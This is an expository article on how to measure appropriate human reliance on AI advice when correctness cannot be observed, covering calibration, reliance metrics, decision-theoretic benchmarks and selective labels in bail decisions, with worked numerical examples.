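# Appropriate reliance on AI when correctness cannot be observed

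## Reliance, calibration and the ways correctness goes unobserved

In the study of how people use computers, appropriate reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) usually means following an AI system's advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure this. It identifies three rival measurement schemes, all of which score the person's decision against a known correct answer.

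Outside the laboratory, the correct answer is often unknown. A lawyer files a brief that an AI system drafted and never learns which precedent the draft left out. A doctor acts on a prediction, and the action makes it impossible to find out whether the prediction was true. People still have to decide whether to rely on the system in these cases. Some of their decisions are surely more sensible than others, but the usual definition of appropriate reliance gives no way of telling which.

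### Trust and reliance

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or adopting it as one's own answer, while trust is an attitude. This distinction comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machinery. Work on AI still takes its definitions from this review, which defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, and the attitude shapes an intention, but circumstances often prevent the person from acting on it. An operator who trusts a controller may leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may also distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway.

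Courts care mostly about behaviour. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, reviewed the rules and guidelines on AI that apply in the New York court system and found that the documents imposing duties on lawyers require them to verify the output and sign for it, and do not invoke trust at all.

Reliance can go wrong in two directions, which Lee and See call misuse and disuse. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The grounding made it clear that the crew had relied on the system too much. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have brought.

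### Calibration

In statistics, calibration is a match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. A system is calibrated if, for every level of confidence c,

P(correct | confidence c) = c

A system is calibrated if, of all the answers it gives with confidence c, a share c is correct. In an invented example, two assistants, A and B, answer the same 200 questions and state the same confidence on each.

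| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Correct answers, A | Correct answers, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 25 (50%) |
| 80% | 100 | 80 (80%) | 65 (65%) |
| 90% | 50 | 45 (90%) | 35 (70%) |

A is calibrated, while B is overconfident at every level, by 10, 15 and 20 percentage points. B's average gap over the 200 answers, called the expected calibration error, is 15 points. An assistant can be calibrated without being accurate. For example, one that put 50% on every yes-or-no question and got half of them right would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration is a property of a group of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong and has no frequency to compare with the stated confidence.

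With the two right-hand columns covered, A and B look identical. Everything that separates them lies in the count of correct answers.

Lee and See call a person's trust in automation calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They also define resolution as how finely trust tracks differences in capability, so a user whose trust barely changes when a system's accuracy falls from 95% to 60% has poor resolution. Functional specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions. For example, a user might trust a chatbot's spelling but not its citations. These concepts all compare trust with capability, so applying them requires knowing the capability first.

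Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that trust calibration "presupposes access to an oracle" that can judge whether outputs are correct. They argue that the idea suited operators of industrial systems, and that researchers then applied it to medicine, policing and finance without examining whether its assumptions still held. But users can calibrate their trust without knowing whether a particular answer is right, provided that somebody has tested the system on enough similar answers to know its accuracy.

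Some such anchor seems hard to do without. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two forecasters who predict whether an investment will double in value. One forecasts 10% for half of the cases and 70% for the other half, an average of 40%. The other always forecasts 50%. If both were calibrated, the investment would have to double in 40% of cases and also in 50% of cases, so at least one forecaster must be miscalibrated, even if no outcomes have been observed. To determine which one, Kong and colleagues assume that the second forecaster is calibrated and correct the first towards it. They can relax this assumption to allow for some error in the second forecaster, but the guarantee is then weaker. Without any such assumption, the contradiction gives no more reason to doubt one forecaster than the other.

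### Four ways for correctness to go unobserved

Ground truth is the answer against which someone scores an output as right or wrong. The term has been used in remote sensing since the 1960s, originally for a measurement taken on the ground to check what an image from above seemed to show. Its meaning has since loosened. In *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, Offenhuber (2025) finds that some researchers use it for the best available measure of an outside fact, and others for the labels that labellers assigned. A third group abandons the idea of a single right answer and treats disagreement between labellers as information. Ground truth can be unavailable for several reasons, which affect a user differently.

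Sometimes feedback arrives too late. A couple who ask an assistant whether to fix their mortgage rate for ten years will know the answer only after ten years, when it can no longer help them choose. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments that show how much appropriate reliance depends on prompt feedback. In the first, 123 undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer always (the helpful chatbot), half the time, or never (the unhelpful one). When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the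 unhelpful one 21% of the time. When they did not see it, the figures were 38% and 48%, which Jones and colleagues read as no advantage for the helpful chatbot. Participants could hardly have checked the advice from their own knowledge, since a separate group of students got only 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers withheld the answers rather than delaying them, so the result applies to late feedback only by extension, because an answer that comes after a decision cannot inform it.

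In other cases, correctness depends on something that never happened. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. A decision-support tool recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Measuring the paths would confirm that the left one is shorter, but nobody can find out how she would have fared on the right one.

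The same gap occurs in hospitals, where the stakes are higher. If doctors judge that a comatose patient will not recover after a cardiac arrest and withdraw life support, no one learns whether the patient would have woken. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) emphasizes that whether the outcome is observed depends on the same prognosis the model is meant to support. For unobserved cases, the study uses experts' guesses about what would have happened. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) compared several equally defensible ways of filling in the missing outcomes. The resulting predictions could differ drastically for patients with unknown outcomes, even though performance on patients with known outcomes was comparable. Performance on the known cases therefore could not show which model to trust for the others. Courts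 face a version of this problem when a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial.

Sometimes the person relying on an output cannot judge it, but someone else could. If a man who cannot read Finnish has an AI system translate a letter into it, any Finnish speaker could quickly tell whether the letter says what he meant. As systems improve, fewer people will be able to check their outputs, and for some outputs there may be no one. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which Bowman and colleagues (2022) define as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires (quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in everyday use the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. It compares this to an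 experimental set-up called consultancy, in which a model argues for an answer and responds to a weaker judge's questions.

Even a checker who is able to verify an AI's work may not know what to check. Williams divides the errors in AI-drafted legal documents into commissions, such as an invented citation, and omissions, such as a controlling precedent that the draft never mentions. A lawyer can look up the citation, but nothing in the draft points to the missing precedent, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research the tool was supposed to save.

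The last possibility is that the "truth" is a label that people constructed. A teacher who uses an AI system to mark essays can check a B only against the marks that other teachers would give, and those teachers may not agree.

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth in machine learning results from decisions about which sources to accept, which categories to use and who assigns them. In one of their examples, a model sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. The investigators then regrouped the same pixels into 5 coarser types, and a newly trained model reached 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what the map is for. Another example is a widely used dataset of mushrooms, labelled edible or poisonous from a field guide. Its makers labelled mushrooms of unknown edibility "poisonous" and kept no record of which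 ones, so a model that correctly recognised one of these as edible would be marked wrong.

Högberg and colleagues consider the objection that a good enough expert simply reports the facts. They reply that radiologists disagree with one another, and with themselves when they read the same image twice. They also deny that more data would solve the problem, because somebody would still have to choose what to collect and how to label it. The examples support a somewhat narrower claim than the paper's. Whether a mushroom is poisonous does not depend on any field guide; people construct only the label, which may be wrong. It is much less clear that there is any fact about the essay that its label could get wrong.

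The difference matters for calibration because the formula above assumes that each question has one correct answer. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built an artificial dataset in which one group of items had no single right label, with 70% of annotators choosing one label and 30% another. They then applied a standard correction for miscalibration, using the majority label as the truth. Measured against the majority labels, the calibration error fell from 3.25% to 1.11%. Measured against the actual spread of opinion, it rose from 6.26% to 9.64%, because the correction made the model confident on items where annotators disagreed. Tao and colleagues propose matching confidence instead to the probability that a randomly chosen expert would give the same label. This suits the essay better than the skin lesion, since a patient who hears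 "70%" will take it as the chance that the lesion is benign, not the share of dermatologists who would call it benign.

### One unchecked output, or a whole class

It is easier to judge how far to rely on an unchecked output when similar outputs have been checked. The man with the Finnish letter may never have it read over. But if a translator has examined a few hundred of the system's other letters and found 95% of them sound, the man can use that figure to estimate whether his own is sound, as long as it resembles the ones the translator read. If nobody has examined any of the system's Finnish, he has no such figure. The same is true for patients whose life support doctors withdrew. Nobody can observe whether any of them would have recovered with continued support, and the patients whose outcomes are observed differ from them in the respect that led the doctors to withdraw it.

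Williams doubts that the easier situation ever holds for legal drafting. When lawyers use software to sort a fixed set of documents into relevant and irrelevant, they can count what it missed because the set has a known size. He argues that a generated document is not a sample from anything, so a judgement about one does not carry over to the next. This argument is more plausible if it means that an error rate is meaningful only after somebody has sorted the documents into kinds of task, which Williams finds no one has yet done for legal work. Taken literally, it would rule out his own proposals, which include shared error metrics and benchmarks for legal AI. The studies he cites do report that commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, but they do not grade how serious the errors were or measure how likely a lawyer was to catch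 them.

### Three standards for deference

Deferring to a system means accepting its judgement on a question in place of one's own. Philosophers and decision theorists have offered three accounts of what makes deference warranted, and none requires the person deferring to look up the right answer afterwards.

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to yield truths. On this view, deferring to an AI system is warranted if the system is reliable on that kind of question, whether or not the user can prove it. Evidentialism is the view that a belief is justified when it fits the believer's evidence. A user may then defer only as far as her own evidence, such as test results or expert testimony, supports the output, however reliable the system is. Decision theory evaluates a choice by the probabilities and stakes before the outcome is known, and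 *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) stresses that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision. Deference is warranted when its expected value, given the user's beliefs and values, is at least as high as that of any alternative, including deciding alone and paying for a second opinion.

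## Scoring reliance against a known answer, and what is left without one

Researchers with an answer key can mark each of a person's decisions as a good or bad use of the system. A hospital or law office that wants to know how well its staff use AI often has only a record of what the system advised and what people did. It can calculate some of the researchers' measures from that record, but not measures of whether people followed the system when they should have.

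### Two ratios

Someone who gives the same answer as an AI system may have relied on it, or may have reached that answer alone. To separate the two, researchers often ask people to answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use this procedure to define two ratios. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is about people who start out wrong and receive correct advice, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is about people who start out right and receive wrong advice:

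RAIR = (cases where the person switched to the correct advice) / (cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right)

RSR = (cases where the person kept the correct answer) / (cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong)

Both ratios run from 0 to 1. A perfect user would score 1 on each, but Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will in practice, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could learn to spot. The ratios exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, since an unchanged answer does not show whose judgement the person relied on.

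In an invented example, an insurance assessor judges whether claims are genuine or fraudulent, then sees an AI system's verdict and may change her own. Her initial verdict differs from the AI's on 40 claims. Because there are only two possible verdicts, either she or the AI is right on each of these. Investigators later establish that the AI was right on 30 and the assessor on the other 10. She had switched to the AI's verdict on 18 of the 30 and kept her own on 7 of the 10, so her RAIR is 18/30 = 0.6 and her RSR is 7/10 = 0.7.

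She reached the right verdict on 25 claims, but she would have been right on 30 if she had switched every time. Her ratios still look respectable because they don't account for how often the AI was right.

The two ratios are also easy to misread separately. An RSR of 0.7 means that the assessor switched to wrong advice 30% of the time. She switched to correct advice 60% of the time, and the gap of 30 percentage points suggests that she could tell good advice from bad. If she had tossed a coin to decide when to switch, there would be no gap on average, and the two ratios would add up to about 1.

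Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI system was 86% accurate, but the researchers selected the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. One group saw only the system's verdict, and the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it.

| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlights |
|---|---|---|
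| RAIR | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| RSR | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| Switched to wrong advice (100% − RSR) | 28.13% | 30.55% |
| Change in accuracy after seeing the advice | −1.56 points | +2.45 points |

The rise in RAIR was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the change in RSR was not significant. The third row suggests that people in the verdict-only group were reluctant to switch at all, since they switched to wrong advice about 28% of the time and to correct advice about 30% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the group's high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. The highlights widened the gap between the two switching rates to about 8 points, which is better evidence that people were telling good advice from bad. Neither group met Schemmer and colleagues' threshold for appropriate reliance, which requires a person with advice to outperform both the person alone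 and the AI alone.

Other experiments show why both ratios matter. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples were associated with a higher RAIR than explanations listing important features, but a lower RSR than no explanation. People may have just followed more advice of every kind, though the two effects can't be directly combined because the comparison groups differ. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar problem with a single overall score. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that they helped people distinguish correct from incorrect advice. An overall score can rise just because people defer more often to a system that is usually right.

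### Rival measures

Researchers have not settled on these ratios. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 took Schemmer and colleagues' approach. Another 10 took the "traditional" view, which applies the usual definition of appropriate reliance to the final decision, regardless of the person's first answer. The other two took the "dominance" view, which is based on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

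These approaches can give the same behaviour opposite-sounding names. Suppose the assessor first calls a claim genuine, the AI calls it fraudulent, she switches, and the claim is in fact fraudulent. This is "appropriate reliance" on the traditional view and "correct AI reliance" for Schemmer and colleagues, but "beneficial over-reliance" on the dominance view. If she and the AI both wrongly call a claim genuine and she keeps her answer, the traditional view counts that as over-reliance, while RAIR and RSR leave the case out.

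The term "over-reliance" can also cover different calculations. The assessor switched to wrong advice three times. Someone could divide this by the 10 claims on which the AI was wrong and report 30%. The formula for over-reliance in the review's appendix divides by all 40 disagreements, which gives 7.5%. A reader who compared the two figures might conclude that one assessor was four times as gullible as another who had behaved identically.

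Raees and Papangelis recommend that researchers standardise their measures. They also doubt how well the existing results apply to real work, since 20 of the 22 experiments recruited novices and 7 used a simulated AI system. Most of the tasks had a fixed right answer, and participants could only accept or reject the AI's answer. Text from a generative AI system often has no fixed right answer, and a person can keep part of it and rewrite the rest. Raees and Papangelis describe measures for this kind of use as highly underexplored.

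### With the answers hidden

Two common measures can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the agreement fraction as the share of all decisions that match the AI's advice, and the switch fraction as the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopted the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis found each measure in 8 experiments, and classify both as measures of reliance rather than appropriate reliance.

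The assessor's switch fraction is 21/40, because she switched to correct advice 18 times and to wrong advice 3 times. If the investigators had never looked into the claims, this figure would be all that remained of her two ratios. Let c be the unknown number of disagreements in which the AI was right. Then

c × RAIR + (40 − c) × (1 − RSR) = 21

This is one equation with three unknowns, and very different assessors satisfy it:

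| Claims the AI was right about | Switches to correct advice | Switches to wrong advice | RAIR | RSR | Final verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 21 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 40 |
| 30 | 21 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 31 |
| 30 | 18 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 25 |
| 30 | 11 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 11 |
| 19 | 0 | 21 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

An assessor who got everything right and one who got everything wrong would leave the same switch fraction behind.

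It helps to know how accurate the AI is overall, even without knowing where it went wrong. In the table, fixing c at 30 rules out the top and bottom rows. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out how much this narrows the possibilities when there are two options and people see the advice straight away, without answering first. If the AI's accuracy is p and the person follows a share A of its recommendations, their result comes to

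|A + p − 1| ≤ final accuracy ≤ 1 − |A − p|

If an AI is right 70% of the time and a person follows 70% of its advice, final accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. A person who could not tell good advice from bad would average 58%, which is worse than the AI alone.

Although the range is wide, it implies that anyone who follows less than a fraction 2p − 1 of the advice must do worse than the AI alone. If a system is 90% accurate, for example, a person who overrides more than a fifth of its recommendations must be making the decisions less accurate. A manager could discover this from a log of accepted and rejected advice without knowing the right answer to any case in it. However, the 90% accuracy must hold for the logged cases, and someone must have checked enough similar cases to establish it.

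Accuracy may not be a meaningful measure of personal and moral advice, which may have no single correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies which AI advisors people choose for such advice when the advisors' decisions and reasoning match their own to different degrees. Researchers can observe these choices without labels, but the choices show what people want from an advisor, which may not be what would serve them best.

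### Judging the outcome or the strategy

Even when the right answer is available, it can be a poor standard for judging reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the usual approach outcome-graded reliance, because it grades each decision by whether the advice turned out to be correct. The paper's first objection is that nobody can know whether their reliance is appropriate until the result comes in. A patient who consults the best doctor in the world and has an unlucky outcome would count as having relied on the doctor inappropriately. The second objection is that identical decisions can receive different grades. If a bank receives two loan applications with identical details, an AI system may predict that both applicants will repay, but one repays and the other defaults. A loan officer who followed the advice both times would be graded right once and wrong once, although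 nothing could have told the two applications apart.

Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which a person should accept the AI's advice when the AI is expected to do better than they would, and otherwise reject it. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person who defers has relied appropriately, even when the AI turns out to be wrong.

The verdict depends on what information goes into the expectation. Someone who knows only the two track records does best by always following the party with the better one, but someone who also looks at the particular case can do better than either party alone. Experienced photographers let the camera set the exposure most of the time but override it in snow, where it tends to go wrong. The advice itself can also be informative. If a system rarely raises false alarms but misses a lot, it makes sense to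 accept its alarms and check the cases it clears. Fok and Weld think explanations seldom add much to this unless they let a person verify the answer, as a path drawn through a maze does.

They also use an example to show that good reliance is not the same as good results. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories. Avery is right 80% of the time alone, Blake 50% and their AI system only 10%, but its explanations let both of them see at once whether it is right. They accept its answer when it is right and otherwise decide for themselves. If the images the AI gets wrong are no harder for them than the rest, their accuracy is

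Avery: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%

Blake: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%

Avery and Blake both have nearly perfect outcome-graded reliance. Blake gets 45% of the images wrong, but the AI was also wrong about those images and Blake rejected its answer, which counts as appropriate reliance. Both would also pass if graded on strategy, so this example doesn't favour strategy-graded reliance. It is a reason not to substitute either kind of reliance for measuring performance, and Fok and Weld recommend overall performance as the better objective. The doctor and loan examples make a stronger case for grading the strategy.

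### Reliance as a decision problem

Strategy-graded reliance needs a definition of "expected to do better" that researchers can apply to data. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides one. It treats the person's first answer and the AI's advice as two recommendations, and compares the real decision-maker with an ideally rational one who must choose between them. The rational decision-maker does not know which recommendation is right in a particular case, but knows how often each is right in cases that look like it.

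In the insurance example, suppose that 28 of the 40 disputed claims are for car accidents and 12 are for water damage. The AI was right about 26 of the car claims but only 4 of the water claims. The score counts one point for each correct verdict and excludes claims on which the assessor and the AI agreed.

Guo and colleagues start with the reliance level, the probability that the decision-maker follows the AI when their recommendations differ. The assessor's reliance level is 21/40, or 52.5%. They then calculate the rational baseline, the best score possible from always following the same party. Here, always following the AI gives the best score, 30.

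The rational benchmark is the best score achievable by choosing case by case, using everything the decision-maker can see. If the type of claim is the only useful clue, the best policy is to follow the AI on car claims and the assessor on water claims, which gives 26 + 8 = 34 correct verdicts. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 28/40, or 70%, and the assessor under-relies on the AI. The benchmark is 4 points above the baseline, which is the most that combining the AI and the assessor could add to the better one alone.

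The assessor scored 25, 9 points short of the benchmark. Guo and colleagues split such a shortfall by calculating what a rational decision-maker would score if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real one did. She would use all 21 switches on car claims, where the AI has the greatest advantage. She could expect 19.5 correct verdicts from those 21 claims, 0.5 from the other 7 car claims and 8 from the water claims, or 28 in total.

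The reliance loss is what the decision-maker loses by following the AI too often or too seldom, here 34 − 28 = 6 points. The discrimination loss is what she loses by following it on the wrong cases, here 28 − 25 = 3 points. Guo and colleagues divide both by the 4 points available from combining human and AI, to compare experiments with different scoring. The two losses have different remedies. Telling the assessor how accurate the AI is might persuade her to switch more often, but to reduce the discrimination loss she would have to learn that the AI is poor at water damage.

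Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed it too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

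Lai and Tan studied fake hotel reviews with an AI that was far more accurate than the participants. Always following the AI beat the participants in every condition, and even a perfectly rational decision-maker would have gained only slightly from consulting the participants, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, and found no clear difference between those who made their own prediction first and those who saw the AI's immediately. In the reanalysis, predicting first lowered the reliance loss but slightly raised the discrimination loss.

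The benchmark in these reanalyses is less certain than the one in the insurance example. Each hotel review is unique, so there is no record of how often the AI was right about reviews exactly like it. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower limit. For the upper limit, they treat the observed outcomes as if they were certain, which would raise the assessor's benchmark from 34 to 40. For the lower limit, they group similar cases together, as the example does with car and water claims. Their main results use the upper limit, and they report that the conclusions also hold with grouped cases. However, the upper limit relies on hindsight, which brings it close to the outcome-graded standard the framework was meant to replace.

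### What each quantity requires

Of the quantities in the framework, only the reliance level needs no labels at all. The others differ in which labels they need:

| Quantity | In the example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 52.5% | The person's first answers, the advice and the final answers |
| Rational baseline | 30 | How often the person and the AI are each right when they disagree |
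| Rational benchmark | 34 | The same, for each kind of case |
| Appropriate reliance level | 70% | The same, for each kind of case |
| Reliance loss | 6 | The same, plus the person's reliance level |
| Actual score | 25 | The right answers to the cases the person decided |
| Discrimination loss | 3 | The right answers to those cases, and how often each party is right in each kind of case |

The baseline, the benchmark and the reliance loss can all be estimated from a labelled sample of other cases. If the insurer investigates a random sample of a few hundred disputed claims, it can use the results to estimate the assessor's reliance loss on claims it never investigated. The sample has to include her first verdicts as well as the AI's, because the AI's accuracy alone does not show who is more likely to be right when they disagree.

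The actual score and the discrimination loss are harder to recover, but the insurer could try to estimate them. Suppose it knows that the assessor switched on 19 car claims and 2 water claims. From the frequencies for each type, it would expect about 25.6 of her 40 final verdicts to be correct, close to the true figure of 25. But this assumes that she noticed nothing relevant beyond the type of claim. If she recognised a forged receipt, her verdict was more likely to be correct than the estimate implies. The estimate leaves out such details, and employers often keep a person in the process because she may notice them.

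### The user's own beliefs in place of measured frequencies

If nobody has ever checked similar cases, there are no frequencies to use. The calculation works just as well with the user's beliefs about how often the AI is right, but it then measures reliance against those beliefs rather than against the AI's observed accuracy.

Suppose the assessor believes, before seeing the 40 disputed claims, that the AI is right in 60% of disagreements of either type. Given this belief, she should switch every time and can expect 24 correct verdicts. By switching on only 21 claims, she can expect 21 × 0.6 + 19 × 0.4 = 20.2. She therefore loses 3.8 expected correct verdicts, which we can calculate without investigating any claim. All of this is reliance loss, because she sees no difference between the claims and so cannot think that she switched on the wrong ones.

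The calculation shows that she did not act on her own beliefs, but it cannot show that those beliefs are wrong. A colleague who thinks the AI is right in only 30% of disagreements, and therefore never switches, expects 28 correct verdicts and loses nothing by his own estimate. If he faced the same 40 claims and gave the same first verdicts as the assessor, he would be right about 10 of them. For the same system and claims, the appropriate reliance level is 100% for her and 0% for him when calculated from their beliefs, but 70% when calculated from the measured frequencies.

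The assessor's beliefs also have to be recorded before the decisions. Otherwise, an observer could explain any 21 switches by supposing that the assessor thought the AI was right about exactly those claims, and no pattern of reliance would count as a mistake.

A user's beliefs can lead to good decisions without being very accurate. The assessor believed the AI was right in 60% of the disagreements, when it was right in 75%. Her error would not have affected her decisions if she had acted on her belief, because any figure above 50% for both types of claim leads to the same policy of always switching. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the dividing line moves away from 50%, but a rough belief may still fall on the correct side. Her colleague's figure of 30% falls on the wrong side. Showing him that would require evidence of the system's reliability, most directly from a set of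 claims with known answers.

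## Bail decisions: outcomes seen only for the people released

A bail court has difficulty assembling a set of cases with known answers, because its own decisions determine which answers it learns. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. In many places the judge also sees a risk assessment tool's estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The court can find out whether the defendant would return only if the judge releases him.

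Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) writes it as a rule about the data, where D = 1 means that the judge released the defendant and Y records whether he came back:

Y = 0 or 1 if D = 1

Y = not observed if D = 0

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds the same problem outside courts, wherever earlier decisions screened people in or out. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

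The missing outcomes affect how a tool learns as well as how anyone can test it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on observed outcomes predicts how released defendants behave, while its users need to know how any defendant would behave if released. Suppose a judge releases defendants with long records only when a relative in the courtroom promises to drive them to the hearing. Most of them return. A model trained on the records, without data about the relatives, will learn that people with long records usually return, and will recommend release even for those who have nobody to drive them.

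### Worst-case bounds

In a hypothetical example, a judge hears 1,000 cases, releases 700 defendants and detains 300. A tool has predicted whether each defendant would return to court if released, and it was right about 560 of the 700 released, or 80%. That figure covers only the people the judge chose to release.

The economist Charles Manski developed a way of handling such gaps, which is to assume nothing about the missing outcomes and work out the extremes. If q is the unknown share of detained defendants about whom the tool was right, then

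overall accuracy = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × q = 0.56 + 0.3q

Since q can be anything from 0 to 1, the tool's accuracy lies between 56% and 86%. Statisticians call such a quantity partially identified, because the data narrow it to a range but not to a single value. The range is 30 points wide because 30% of defendants were detained, so collecting more cases in the same proportions would not narrow it.

To decide how far to rely on the tool, the judge needs to know whether it predicts better than she does. Her own accuracy is also only partly known. If 580 of the 700 released defendants returned, she was right about those 580 and about an unknown number of the 300 she detained, so her accuracy is between 58% and 88%. If she compared the two ranges directly, she would conclude that the tool could be anywhere from 32 percentage points less accurate than she is to 28 points more accurate.

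The possible range is narrower than that. When the tool also predicted that a detained defendant would not return, the judge and the tool are either both right or both wrong. Among the detained, their accuracy can therefore differ only on defendants the tool would have released. Suppose there are 100 of these. The tool is 20 correct predictions behind the judge among the released, and among these 100 it could be up to 100 ahead or 100 behind. Overall, it is between 12 points less accurate and 8 points more accurate than she is. The judge still cannot tell whether to prefer the tool's predictions to her own, but the range has shrunk from 60 points to 20, and it would shrink further if she and the tool agreed on more of the detentions.

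### Assumptions that narrow the range

Analysts can narrow the range for the tool's accuracy by making assumptions about the detained defendants or about how cases reach judges. The table adds these assumptions to the example one at a time.

| Assumption | Added figures | Tool's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 56–86% |
| Detentions that nearly every judge would order are correct | 120 such detentions, of which the tool agrees with 110 | 67–85% |
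| The tool's accuracy on detained defendants is within 10 points of its accuracy on released ones | 70–90% accuracy on the detained | 77–83% |
| The court assigns cases to judges at random | A lenient colleague releases 900 of 1,000, and the tool is right about 700 of them | 70–80% |
| The tool is as accurate on detained defendants as on released ones | 80% accuracy on the detained | 80% |

The last assumption is the most convenient and the hardest to believe. A more careful version compares detained defendants only with released ones who have the same recorded characteristics. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), this gives a single figure only if outcomes are missing at random among people with the same characteristics and every kind of defendant has some chance of release. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design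 and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, object to the first condition because judges probably act on information that no dataset records. The second condition can fail because of the law. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so there would be no released defendants to compare them with.

Treating unanimous detentions as correct has a different drawback. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes this method, which fills in a bad outcome wherever several decision-makers consistently reject a case. It cannot reveal mistakes that judges share, and finding those is one of the main reasons to want a tool. The 10-point limit is a guess. With a 20-point limit, the range would be 74% to 86%.

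Random assignment requires weaker assumptions. If the two judges receive similar defendants, the tool's overall accuracy must be about the same in both caseloads, so the lenient judge's narrower range applies to both. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) warns that every method of filling in the missing labels depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. Using random assignment doesn't require filling in labels, and a court can partly check whether the assignment was random by comparing the judges' caseloads. But it doesn't show what the 100 defendants whom even the lenient judge detained would have done if released.

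### Lenient and strict judges in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) is the best-known study to use differences between judges. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, using only information judges had at the bail hearing, and asked whether it could choose whom to release better than the judges did.

Their comparison starts with the people whom lenient judges released, because all their outcomes are known. The algorithm ranks these people by risk and hypothetically detains the riskiest until the share still free matches a stricter judge's release rate. In the example, the lenient colleague released 900 people, and the algorithm would detain 200 of them, leaving 700. If 90 of those 700 missed court, compared with 120 of the 700 whom the stricter judge released, the algorithm made the better selection. No step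 requires guessing what a detained defendant would have done. However, because the method can only make a lenient judge stricter, it cannot test what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges detain.

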